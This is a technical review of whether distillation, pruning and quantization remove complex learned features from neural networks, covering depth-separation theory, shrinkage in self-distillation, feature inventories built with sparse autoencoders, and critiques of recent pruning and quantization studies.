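The best evidence on whether losing high-order components matters is the replacement test by Ren and colleagues. They replaced a trained network's activations with the output of the 7-layer disentangler and left the classification step unchanged. Accuracy rose, by at most about 5 percentage points. They tested five networks, from ResNet-8 to ResNet-44, trained on between 200 and 50,000 images.

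The gains suggest that the classifiers performed better without their complex components, but the inclusion of ResNet-8 makes this less certain. A ResNet-8 has only 7 nonlinear layers, which are much narrower than the disentangler's, so it has no components above order 7 to remove, and any gain for this network must have another cause. Perhaps a network trained to imitate another smooths out some of the original's errors, particularly those from memorising a few training images.

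Smoothing could also raise accuracy in the deeper networks. Removing complex components might lower a ResNet-44's accuracy by one percentage point while smoothing raises it by three, and the experiment would show only the net gain of two. Repeating the replacement with a 25-layer disentangler could separate the effects, because it also smooths the activations but keeps more of the complex components. If accuracy rose more with 25 layers than with 7, the components between those depths would be useful after all.

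The distillation experiment also gives a less favourable result for what looks like nearly the same replacement. In the supplement's example, Ren and colleagues report that the 7-layer student's test accuracy is 3.48% lower than the original network's. Differences in how they trained the two 7-layer networks, or in the classification step that followed, might explain the discrepancy. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 7-layer approximation as harmless in general, even on CIFAR-10.

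With those reservations, the replacement test shows that a classifier can lose a good deal of its last layer's activity without becoming less accurate, because it only has to give the right class the highest score. Suppose the score for "cat" is 4 points above the score for "dog", and removing the complex components lowers the "cat" score by 1 point. The network still classifies the image as a cat. Removing the components affects accuracy only on images where it changes which class scores highest.

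### Harder tasks

Some tasks are less forgiving. In Ren and colleagues' imitation test, 19-layer networks learned to copy random networks of different depths, each of which output a block of 8 × 8 × 64 numbers.

In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report that when the random network had no nonlinear layers, the component of order 4 or less was far larger than the rest. When the network had 80 nonlinear layers, the components labelled 7 and 13 became much stronger. A 7-layer student could not reproduce the component labelled 13.

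In these tasks, the loss is the error in the output numbers. If the 19-layer network has learned the task well, any part of its output that a 7-layer approximation leaves out adds directly to the error. These tasks lack the margin that protects a classifier, so the part of the activations that could be dropped in the CIFAR-10 test would be needed for the correct output here.

These tasks are limited as models of real difficulty. The number of layers in a random network is only an upper limit on the complexity of its output, by the same reasoning that Ren and colleagues apply to trained networks, and few practical problems resemble copying a random network. But the tasks do show that the complexity of what a network learns depends on its task, so the result of a replacement test on one task may not hold for another.

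Losing a complex feature can harm classification just as much when the label depends on that feature. In Lampinen and colleagues' hard task, a network that could no longer tell whether the four inputs had an odd sum would have to guess, however well it preserved its other features.

Photographs of similar species probably fall in between. In other experiments, Ren and colleagues used classifiers for bird species and dog breeds, which often differ in small details. Because the complex components they visualized contained both fine detail and noise, a 7-layer replacement might remove information that these classifiers need. The replacement test they describe used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include things as different as ships and frogs.

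### Scope and replication

The evidence on compression and distillation comes from one type of teacher, one dataset and one student design, with no control network for either comparison. The CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so many of the features that Fel and colleagues found to be complex in a larger classifier, such as whiskers and insect legs, would hardly be visible. If the original network couldn't learn these features, the comparisons can't show whether compression or distillation removes them.

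The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. In the preprint's abstract, Ren and colleagues proposed the method as a way to analyse the success of compression and distillation. In the published abstract, they say it gives "new insights" into these techniques, which is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a later study that applies the complexity-order decomposition to another compressed or distilled network. The most useful repeat could use the same method and add a 7-layer network trained only on the labels, a narrow student with fewer weights than its teacher, and a student deep enough to contain the teacher's complex components. The deep student matters most, because testing whether distillation passes on those components requires a student that can contain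 them.

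## Theory: which parts of a function a student can and will learn

A seven-layer student cannot contain a component that takes thirteen layers to compute, however long it trains. A student with enough layers may still fail to learn that component, because training finds some functions more readily than others. Theorists have studied these two limits separately. Results on depth show that a shallow network would need an enormous number of neurons to compute certain functions that a deep network can compute. Results on training show that distillation can weaken the parts of a function that are slow to learn, although in at least one setting it teaches a student features it would otherwise miss.

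### Functions that need depth

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds a sharply zigzagging function, or sawtooth, by applying one simple function over and over:

m(x) = 2x for x from 0 to ½, and 2(1 − x) for x from ½ to 1

The graph of m rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and two layers of two neurons can compute it. The graph of m(m(x)) has two peaks, because m(x) covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so k applications take 2k layers and give 2^(k−1) peaks.

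A shallow network has to make its peaks by adding functions, which is much less efficient than applying one function to the output of another. Networks with the usual nonlinear step compute functions made of straight pieces. Adding two such functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while applying one to the output of the other can multiply them. A network with l layers of w neurons therefore computes a function with at most (2w)^l pieces.

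Telgarsky uses this limit in a classification problem with n = 2^k evenly spaced points, labelled 0 and 1 alternately. The deep network gets every point right. A function with t pieces can cross the threshold of ½ at most 2t − 1 times, so it splits the points into at most 2t groups of neighbours that all receive the same prediction. In a group of three or more, at least a third of the predictions are wrong. The share of errors is therefore at least

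(n − 4t) / 3n

For k = 43, the deep network has 86 layers and 172 neurons in total. A two-layer network with 524,288 neurons in each layer still gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result to convolutional networks and to the average error over a range of inputs. For every k, some network with 2k³ + 8 layers computes a function that no network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can approximate with an average error below 1/64. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version where the deep network needs only on the order of k² layers.

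These bounds are weak for networks of ordinary size. In the 2015 construction, a 30-layer network applies m 15 times. The bound then rules out only a seven-layer network with one neuron per layer. Ren and colleagues' student had hundreds of channels. The theorems therefore don't show that a 31-layer classifier computes anything a wide seven-layer network could not.

### Why trained networks may not use such functions

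Telgarsky proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. After 20 applications of m, moving the input by about a millionth turns a peak into a trough. A network could learn this pattern only from examples that close together. Even if a trained network did contain such a function, quantization could easily destroy it, because a rounding error of the same size in the first layer would scramble the output.

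The advantage of depth also depends on how one measures a network's complexity. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm that reflects the size of the network's weights instead of its number of neurons. Applying m a total of L times gives a sawtooth whose norm is at least (2^L − 1) · 2^L at any depth, which is more than a million for L = 10. Many training recipes penalise large weights, which would discourage the sawtooth in a deep teacher as well as in a shallow student.

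Telgarsky notes that the sawtooth theorem covers only a narrow family of functions, and the 2016 paper leaves open which other functions need depth. Depth doesn't help with arbitrary patterns. Given enough points with random labels, even a deep network of fixed size will very probably get at least a quarter of them wrong.

We therefore need measurements to show that trained networks depend on their depth. For example, Kim and Lim found that language models predict text worse without the joint computations of neighbouring layers. The depth limit matters only for students with fewer layers than their teachers, not for quantized or ordinarily pruned networks, which keep their layers.

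### How repeated distillation shrinks weak patterns

Theorists often isolate the effect of training by studying self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as its teacher. This student could match the teacher exactly, so a lack of capacity can't explain any difference between them.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, study models that fit their targets subject to a penalty on rough functions. One can split the targets into the patterns described earlier, each with an eigenvalue d, which is small if the pattern separates inputs that the model treats as nearly alike. Let z be the amount of one pattern in the targets and f the amount in the fitted function. In a simplified form, training minimises

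(f − z)² + c · f²/d

The first term is the error and the second is the penalty, whose strength is c. A small d makes a pattern expensive. The minimum, where the derivative is zero, is at

f = z · d/(d + c)

Training the student to match f multiplies the pattern by d/(d + c) again. The table shows how much of each pattern is left when c = 0.1.

| Round of training | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
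| 1 (teacher) | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 (student) | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 3 (student's student) | 75% | 13% | 0.08% |

The table simplifies by keeping c the same in every round. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix the training error that the model must reach in each round, which determines c. Because the targets shrink from round to round, c grows, and weak patterns fade faster than in the table. Eventually the targets become so small that a function equal to zero everywhere meets the required error, and the solution collapses to it.

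Mobahi and colleagues also ran many rounds of self-distillation with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose at first and later fell, as one would expect if early rounds removed noise and later ones removed useful patterns.

In this theory, teacher and student have the same features, because training changes only how much weight each feature gets. A weak pattern loses influence on the output, but the features that could produce it remain. A real network learns its own features, so it might never learn a feature that contributes so little to the output.

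### Exaggerated confidence

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, prove a similar result without the penalty, for linear models that train by gradient descent and stop early. After training for time t, such a model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−dt) of a pattern with eigenvalue d. If its targets come from a teacher that trained for time T, the fraction is

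(1 − e^(−dt)) · (1 − e^(−dT))

Suppose the teacher and student both train for a time of 2. The teacher learns 86% of a strong pattern (d = 1) and 18% of a weak one (d = 0.1), while the student learns 75% and 3%. The student is not just a less trained version of the teacher, because the teacher had already learned 13% of the weak pattern by the time it had learned 75% of the strong one.

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the effect of early stopping in gradient descent. Mobahi and colleagues had argued that distillation and early stopping have opposite effects, but they defined early stopping as accepting a larger training error in a model with a penalty.

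Students often fail to match their teachers' outputs. To find a pattern in the mismatch, Nagarajan and colleagues compared the probabilities that teacher and student assigned to the teacher's top class on each example. In all 18 of their image settings, students tended to be even less confident than their teachers on test images where the teacher's confidence was low. With text, students were more often overconfident where the teacher was already confident, and four settings with teachers and students of different sizes showed no clear pattern. Students also exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels in self-distillation, where both networks have the same architecture, so a small student's lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

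To connect this with eigenvalues, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images. A network can fit a wrong label only if it separates the image from others it treats as similar, which requires patterns with small eigenvalues. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and the student had even less. The patterns that distillation weakened here were mostly harmful, and the student's test accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 69.8% for a teacher of the same design.

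Shrinkage hurts the student when the teacher has only partly learned a useful pattern. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher to fit all its training labels and another to fit only half of them. Distillation raised the student's accuracy with the first teacher and lowered it with the second. They suggest that the second teacher had not finished learning some important patterns, and that distillation left the student even further from learning them. Complex features might be vulnerable to this, since Fel and colleagues found that they tend to appear late in training.

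The evidence for this last step is thin. Nagarajan and colleagues mainly tracked the first-layer weights of small networks, along directions in which the raw images vary a lot or a little. Their results for deeper layers, where features such as whiskers would form, are only preliminary.

### Supervision complexity

A smaller student has different eigenvalues from its teacher, so a pattern that is easy for the teacher may be hard for the student. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure how hard a set of targets is for a particular student by its supervision complexity:

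Y′ K⁻¹ Y

Y is the list of the teacher's outputs on the training examples, and Y′ is the same list written as a row. K is the table of how similarly the student treats each pair of examples. For a neural network, K is the neural tangent kernel, in which two examples are similar if a small change to the weights that raises the output on one also raises it on the other.

The formula squares each pattern's size in the targets, divides it by the pattern's eigenvalue and adds up the results. In the earlier example, two inputs had a similarity of 0.9, and their patterns had eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The targets (1, 1) have a complexity of 2/1.9, or about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a complexity of 2/0.1 = 20. If a student gives the two inputs a similarity of only 0.5, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.5 and the complexity of (1, −1) drops to 2/0.5 = 4.

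Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, for two classes and a fixed K, the following holds with high probability:

student's error ≤ teacher's error + margin loss + complexity term + sampling term

The margin loss is high when the student disagrees with the teacher on the training examples, or agrees with a score below a chosen margin γ. The complexity term is

(2√(Y′K⁻¹Y) + 2) · √Tr(K) / (γn)

where n is the number of examples and Tr(K) is the sum of the similarities of each example with itself. The sampling term shrinks as n grows.

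The bound contains a trade-off. Very simple targets are easy to learn, but a teacher that gives them may make more errors. Raising the temperature makes targets simpler by moving them towards zero, but it also lowers the student's scores, which increases the margin loss. Halving every target and halving γ to match would leave the main part of the complexity term unchanged. A real gain requires targets that rely less on patterns with small eigenvalues. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that higher temperatures also reduced this reliance.

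At the start of a weak student's training, the outputs of a fully trained teacher were about as complex for the student as random labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore saved copies of the teacher at successive stages of its training and had the student learn from each in turn. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56 teacher that reached 72.0% accuracy.

| Student | Trained alone | Finished teacher | Sequence of teachers |
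|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (weak) | 47.3% | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 67.7% | 71.6% | 71.4% |

The weak student gained another six points from the sequence, so some of what it failed to learn from the finished teacher was within its capacity. A student large enough to hold a feature may therefore still lack it after ordinary distillation because of how it was taught.

The bound covers only the overall error and doesn't identify which features a student loses. In the experiments, students were more accurate when their kernels resembled the teacher's, but agreement with the teacher's predictions on the training set was not clearly related to accuracy.

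### Features a student learns only from its teacher

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a case in which a student learns more features when trained on soft targets. In the paper's multi-view model, each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. For example, a classifier can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, but some photographs don't show the wheels.

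Suppose there are two classes, cars with wheels and headlights, and cats with ears and eyes. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first, and 10% show only the second. Every image also contains a feature from the other class at a tenth of the normal strength. For example, a headlight may look slightly like a cat's eye.

A network that trains on the labels alone quickly learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights determine which. If it learns wheels and ears, it can classify 90% of the training images. Once it does so confidently, these images hardly affect the weights. The other 10% are too few to teach it a new feature, so it memorises them. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but only 90% on new ones.

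Several networks with different starting weights together learn all four features. For a car whose headlights look slightly like eyes, their combined outputs for "car" and "cat" are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that detects only ears would output 0 for "cat". Training it to match the combined output keeps changing its weights until it also detects eyes, even though it already classifies every training image correctly.

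The theorem makes this precise for two-layer convolutional networks and a large number of classes, each with two features. Every feature is a fixed direction in small patches of the image, at right angles to all the others. A small fraction μ of the images show only one of their class's features at full strength. With high probability, the share of new images that each model gets wrong is then:

| Model | Error |
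|---|---|
| One network trained on labels | about 0.5μ |
| Ensemble of several networks | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Network distilled from one other network | at most 0.26μ |

The last figure requires the two features of a class to be about equally strong. Each network then misses a given feature half the time, so both miss it about a quarter of the time.

Real students recover less of an ensemble's gain than the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-100, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, an ensemble of ten reached 76.9%, and students of the ensemble averaged 73.6%, a little over a third of the gain. With a much wider network, students recovered about 70% of it. Combining ten ResNet-34 students raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 75.6%, so each one probably still lacked something that others had learned. Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that students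 learn most of the ensemble's features is therefore too strong for ResNet-34. They based it on the finding that an ensemble of ten students did little or no better than the original ensemble.

Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that a student has more features. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that distillation can help linear models, which learn no features, and that it helps on CIFAR-100 even when it begins late in training. They also cite *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) for the idea that distillation leads to solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. A late start is compatible with the multi-view model, however, because in the theorem on self-distillation the student finishes ordinary training before distillation begins.

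### What the theorems predict for complex features

The shrinkage results and the multi-view model do not conflict, because they describe different situations. The shrinkage proofs cover models with fixed features, which Allen-Zhu and Li also tested. On CIFAR-100, one kind of fixed-feature model reached at best 31.9% accuracy alone and 38.3% as an ensemble, but a student of the ensemble reached only 31.4%. A student with fixed features cannot acquire the ones it lacks. Real networks can form new features, so the same student may gain a feature it had missed by chance and also lose part of a pattern that is hard to learn.

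The theorems also use "complex" in different senses.

| Result | What makes something complex | Prediction for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Depth separation (Telgarsky) | It needs many layers | A much shallower student cannot compute it without enormous width |
| Shrinkage (Mobahi and colleagues; Nagarajan and colleagues) | It has a small eigenvalue | The student relies on it less than the teacher does |
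| Supervision complexity (Harutyunyan and colleagues) | The targets rely on patterns with small eigenvalues in the student's own kernel | The guarantee on accuracy becomes weaker |
| Multi-view model (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Nothing; all features are equally simple | The student gains features that it would have missed by chance |

The multi-view features have a complexity order of 1, since a single neuron can detect each of them in a patch. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the patches could also be the activations of an earlier layer, in which case the features might take many layers to compute. But the theory would then assume that the layers that compute those activations already exist, whereas a student that starts from random weights has to learn them.

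None of these theorems covers pruning or quantization, or directly addresses a feature like whiskers, which a classifier builds up over many layers and which has only a small effect on its output. The distillation loss suggests that a student might not learn such a feature. At high temperatures, this loss amounts to the squared difference between the two networks' logits. If fur typically changes the "cat" logit by 1 and whiskers change it by 0.1, leaving out whiskers adds about a hundredth as much to the loss as leaving out fur. Even a student with enough layers to detect whiskers would then have little pressure to learn them from the teacher's outputs.

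## Feature inventories: what teacher, student and pruned network share

In theory, a student may never learn a feature that has little effect on its teacher's outputs. Researchers can look for such gaps by listing each network's features and counting how many they share. Students share more features with their teachers than networks trained alone do. The counts for pruned language models are harder to trust because they depend on how researchers build the lists. Nobody has yet used such lists to check whether the features that disappear are the complex ones.

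### How to match features

Features don't come with labels, so researchers have to decide which ones correspond across two networks. They can do this by running both networks on the same inputs and correlating the strengths of their features. Suppose that on four photographs, a fur feature in the teacher has strengths of 0, 1, 0 and 2, and a feature in the student has strengths of 0, 3, 1 and 6. The correlation is 0.99, so the two features match, even though the student's values are about three times as large.

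A second way is to compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This requires the two networks to have corresponding neurons. A pruned network keeps the original's neurons, but the neurons of a student that starts from random weights don't correspond to its teacher's.

To count shared features, researchers must set a similarity threshold and a matching rule. Suppose the original network has separate, perpendicular directions for cats and dogs, and the pruned network has only one direction, halfway between them. Each original direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the merged one, so one-way matching with a threshold of 0.7 counts both features as surviving. A stricter rule counts only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. At most one feature survives under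 this rule, because the merged direction can have only one best match.

A match rate also needs a baseline, the rate one would get if the network had not changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. With 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% were shared. If autoencoders like these, trained independently on a model and its compressed version, also shared 30% of their features, the compression might have changed nothing.

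### Students and teachers

Kang and Kim compared 20 ResNet-18 students, 20 control networks of the same design and 20 ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100. They took the activations just before the classification step and extracted each network's 50 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then grouped components that correlated across networks. The method comes from Jiang, Baek and Kolter's *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023). It uses a table to record which networks have learned each group and which images contain it.

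| Networks compared | Shared groups of features |
|---|---|
| Students and teachers | 170 |
| Students and controls | 132 |
| Controls and teachers | 96 |

The students have more in common with the much deeper teachers than with controls of their own design, which is good evidence that distillation passes on particular features. A noise floor would make the evidence stronger. To get one, Kang and Kim could divide the 20 controls into two sets and count the groups those sets share.

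Kang and Kim also found that the controls had many rare features, meaning groups active on only a few images, while the students had far fewer. On an average image, the students used about 60 features, the controls 71 and the teachers 59. They conclude that distillation acts as a regularizer that removes features specific to a few training images. The teachers also had few rare features, and the students' distribution nearly matched theirs. The students were therefore imitating their teachers, and the missing features are not evidence that they lost something the teachers had.

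Each network contributes only 50 components, so the average of 71 features per image must count every feature that any of the 20 networks uses. This total depends on how much the networks overlap. If each network uses 30 features on an image, the total is 30 when all 20 use the same ones, but 125 when they share 25 and each adds 5 of its own. The students' lower total may therefore mean only that they resemble one another more than the controls do. Greater similarity among the students could also remove rare features from the list, because a feature that only one network has will usually be active on fewer images than one that many networks have. Counting features separately for each network and then averaging would show whether individual students use fewer features.

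Part of the change also seems to happen without a teacher. Kang and Kim trained further networks on softened labels derived from the networks' own mistakes, such as how often they confused beavers with otters. These networks also used fewer features per image than the controls and had fewer rare ones. Kang and Kim don't report how many features these networks shared with the teachers. If that number were well above 96, soft labels alone would explain some of the students' resemblance to their teachers.

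These results provide little evidence about complex features. Principal components mainly capture features that account for a lot of variance, and Lampinen and colleagues found that hard features account for less of it even when a network has learned them perfectly. A student could lack its teacher's whisker detector without changing these counts.

### Regions of the image

An older approach counts the parts of an image that a network takes information from. Cheng and colleagues, in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, worked out how much random noise they could add to each small square of an image without noticeably changing a layer's activations. A square that tolerates little noise must contain information the layer retains. They counted a square as a visual concept if it tolerated at least about 18% less noise than a typical background square. A follow-up,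 *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022), uses a similar definition and calls such squares knowledge points.

For VGG-16 trained on photographs of birds, the teacher averaged 34.0 concepts on the bird at one late layer, compared with 29.6 for the student and 22.5 for the control. With photographs of mammals, the averages at the same layer were 36.8, 36.0 and 36.5, so distillation made no clear difference there.

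In most of their other experiments, Cheng and colleagues used teachers pretrained on ImageNet, so the students could benefit indirectly from a large set of images that the controls never saw. Even so, ResNet-152 students had slightly fewer concepts on the bird images than their controls at all three layers tested.

These figures can't show whether shrinking a network removes features, because every student had the same architecture as its teacher. They also count places in the image rather than features. Two networks may both use a bird's head, one for the length of its beak and the other for its colour.

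### Teachers that are too large

A large difference in size between teacher and student, known as the capacity gap, can make distillation less effective. In *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024) looked for the gap's effect on features. They call the features found only in the student "distilled features" and those found only in its control "residual features". In their pictures, the distilled features mostly lie on the object, while the residual features are more diffuse and often lie in the background.

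They also give each layer a relevance score from 0 to 1, which is the correlation between the layer's activations and a language model's numerical representation of the class names. They compare a ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-101 with one trained alone and one taught through an intermediate ResNet-50.

| Layer group | Trained alone | Taught by ResNet-101 | Taught through ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
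| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.0022 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 0.0039 | 0.0035 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0057 | 0.0045 | 0.0074 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0052 | 0.0082 |

The student learned less relevant features from direct teaching than it would have learned alone, but more relevant ones with an intermediate teacher. A ResNet-18 can evidently form more relevant features than it learned from the ResNet-101, so lack of capacity can't fully explain its low score. Harutyunyan and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a fully trained teacher with a sequence of easier ones.

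However, all of these correlations are tiny, and Adhane and colleagues don't report how much they vary between repeated runs. The comparison also lacks a student taught by an ordinary ResNet-50, so we can't tell whether the intermediate network passed on something from the ResNet-101 or was simply a more suitable teacher.

The capacity gap doesn't always prevent transfer. In Kang and Kim's experiments, ResNet-18 students came to share many features with teachers deeper than a ResNet-101. The two results are compatible, because a student can share more features with its teacher without those features becoming more relevant to the class names.

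### Matching activations or outputs

Training a student to match its teacher's internal activations could help it learn features that barely affect the teacher's outputs, because the training loss then weights each feature by how strongly it appears in the activations. Features that appear only weakly in the activations still get little weight.

In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the student's main layers only to match four of the teacher's layers. Unlike most recipes, theirs applied an output loss only to the classifier on top, which they trained on the correct labels. On three sets of photographs, this raised accuracy by up to 15% over standard approaches, and the relative gain was largest on the hardest set.

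Training depended on the choice of layers, and it failed in 6 of 12 cases when Cooper and colleagues used the customary ones, at the end of each stage of the teacher. They therefore scored each layer by how well it separates the classes and how much variety it retains within each class. In the convolutional teachers, this score fell towards the end of the network, where the layers discard differences between images of the same class. Those differences may include features that a student could not recover from the teacher's answers.

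Adhane and colleagues compared matching a teacher's activations with matching its outputs, using ResNet-50 networks. Activation matching gave higher relevance scores in all eight comparisons, which covered four layers and two sets of images. In the last layer on CIFAR-10, for example, activation matching scored 0.079, output matching 0.059 and the control 0.042. But an attention-based method, which also uses the teacher's internal layers, scored below output matching in six of the eight comparisons.

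Matching activations therefore probably passes on more of what a teacher represents, if the layers are well chosen. The evidence is indirect, since Cooper and colleagues measured accuracy and Adhane and colleagues measured relevance. A direct test would repeat Kang and Kim's inventory with both kinds of student.

### Pruned language models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three language models, each with 1 or 2 billion weights, before and after pruning. They used two pruning methods to remove up to 60% of the weights, without retraining. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input activation, then removes the weights with the lowest scores, so a small weight can stay if its input is large.

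They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 1B, whose perplexity (lower is better) was 64 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Magnitude: features surviving | Magnitude: perplexity | Wanda: features surviving | Wanda: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
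| 20% | 73.2% | 94 | 83.9% | 286 |
| 30% | 52.1% | 333 | 66.9% | 822 |
| 60% | 1.2% | over 1 million | 17.3% | about 111,000 |

Borobia and colleagues emphasise that Wanda preserves more features, which it did in all three models. But at 20% and 30% in this table, the model that kept more features predicted text much worse, so a high survival rate evidently doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

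The same caution applies to a second test, in which Borobia and colleagues used a published dictionary for the original Gemma 3 to reconstruct the pruned models' activations. When Wanda had removed half the weights, the dictionary left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% for the original model. They conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on such models. But the pruned model's perplexity was about 34,000, so although its activations still consisted of features from the dictionary, these can't have been the right ones for the input text.

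Most surprisingly, Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survived pruning more often than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, which still worked well after Wanda removed 30% of its weights. Its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, and 95.7% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share many weights with one another, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

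### Shared seeds

The noise floor casts doubt on these survival rates. When Borobia and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched, yet 50% to 80% matched between the original and lightly pruned models. They, however, take the difference as proof that they are measuring real effects of pruning.

This result points to a problem with the comparison. A pruned model can hardly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, so the dictionaries must have had something else in common, probably the seed. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference when comparing models, and two dictionaries with the same seed start from the same random directions. If training moves these directions only part of the way from their starting points, matching directions in the two dictionaries will remain similar whether or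 not pruning changed the feature.

This could also make rare features appear robust. Training changes a feature's direction in the dictionary mainly when the feature is active. Over 20,000 training steps of 2,048 tokens each, a feature active on 1% of tokens is active about 410,000 times, and one active on 0.001% is active about 410 times. The rare feature may therefore stay close to its random starting direction in both dictionaries and be counted as a survivor.

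Some of the results fit this explanation. Removing half of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude pruning raised its perplexity above a million, which made the model useless, yet 22.5% of the rarest fifth of features "survived", compared with 0.1% of the most frequent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared dictionaries trained with different seeds and found that the features that fail to reappear are mostly low-frequency ones, triggered by the surface form of the text. Rare features would then be the least reproducible across seeds but the most durable under pruning, where the seeds were probably the same.

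Borobia and colleagues could use their existing dictionaries to test how much the survival rates depend on a shared starting point, by matching the seed 0 dictionary from the original model with the seed 1 dictionary from the pruned one. If the survival rate fell to around 3%, the original figures would mostly reflect the shared starting point. Until they run this test, the rates are more useful for ranking pruning methods than for estimating how many features a model keeps, and even the ranking could change.

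### Whether surviving features matter

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive pruning are the ones a model relies on most. For each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features, they set the feature to zero, rebuilt the activations from the dictionary, fed them back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3, the average changes were 0.695 and 0.696, and the two groups differed by no more than 1.2% in any model. They conclude that survival does not predict causal importance.

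The near-identical numbers probably have a simpler cause, the dictionary's reconstruction error. Their dictionary for Gemma 3 missed 37% of the variance in the activations, so rebuilding them would change the predictions considerably even without removing any feature. If the comparison was with the untouched model, as the description suggests, both groups' results would include this error, which would be much larger than the effect of any single feature. Suppose rebuilding alone changes the predictions by 0.690, and removing a feature adds 0.005 for one group and 0.006 for the other. The totals would differ by only 0.1%, even though removing a feature from the second group has a 20% larger effect.

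*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes a design that avoids the problem by leaving unchanged the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. The researchers then either set chosen features to zero or restore them to their values from before quantization. If they change no features, the model stays exactly as it was, so any effect must come from changing the chosen features.

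### Quantized language models

Using one dictionary for both models avoids the problem of seeds. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used published dictionaries for two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing them. Duan ran the original and quantized versions of each model on the same text and correlated each feature's strengths between the two versions. Comparing a model with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the method itself adds no noise.

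A feature counts as surviving if its correlation with the original is above 0.9. If quantization adds independent noise with v times the feature's original variance, the correlation is 1/√(1 + v), so the feature survives if v is below about 23%.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
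| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

The 8-bit result is reassuring about a commonly used format. The 4-bit result may be too pessimistic, because Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, while engineers often use more careful methods. Survival rates also depend on the correlation threshold. At 6 bits in Pythia, 80% of features survive at a threshold of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. Most features that failed at 6 bits still had a correlation above 0.5, so they became noisier but did not vanish. A fixed dictionary may also count a feature as damaged when the quantized model represents it along a new direction.

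Duan's main claim is that this damage may not show up in perplexity. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6%, although 18.7% of its features no longer met the threshold. This example is weaker than it seems, because the original model's perplexity was 459 in the main test, and Borobia and colleagues call a figure of 410 for the same model anomalously high. When Duan repeated the test with longer passages, perplexity again improved at 7 bits, from 46.4 to 43.4. The improvement is therefore repeatable, but a test in which rounding the weights helps may not represent normal use. In Pythia, the damage did show up in perplexity, which rose by 15% at 6 bits.

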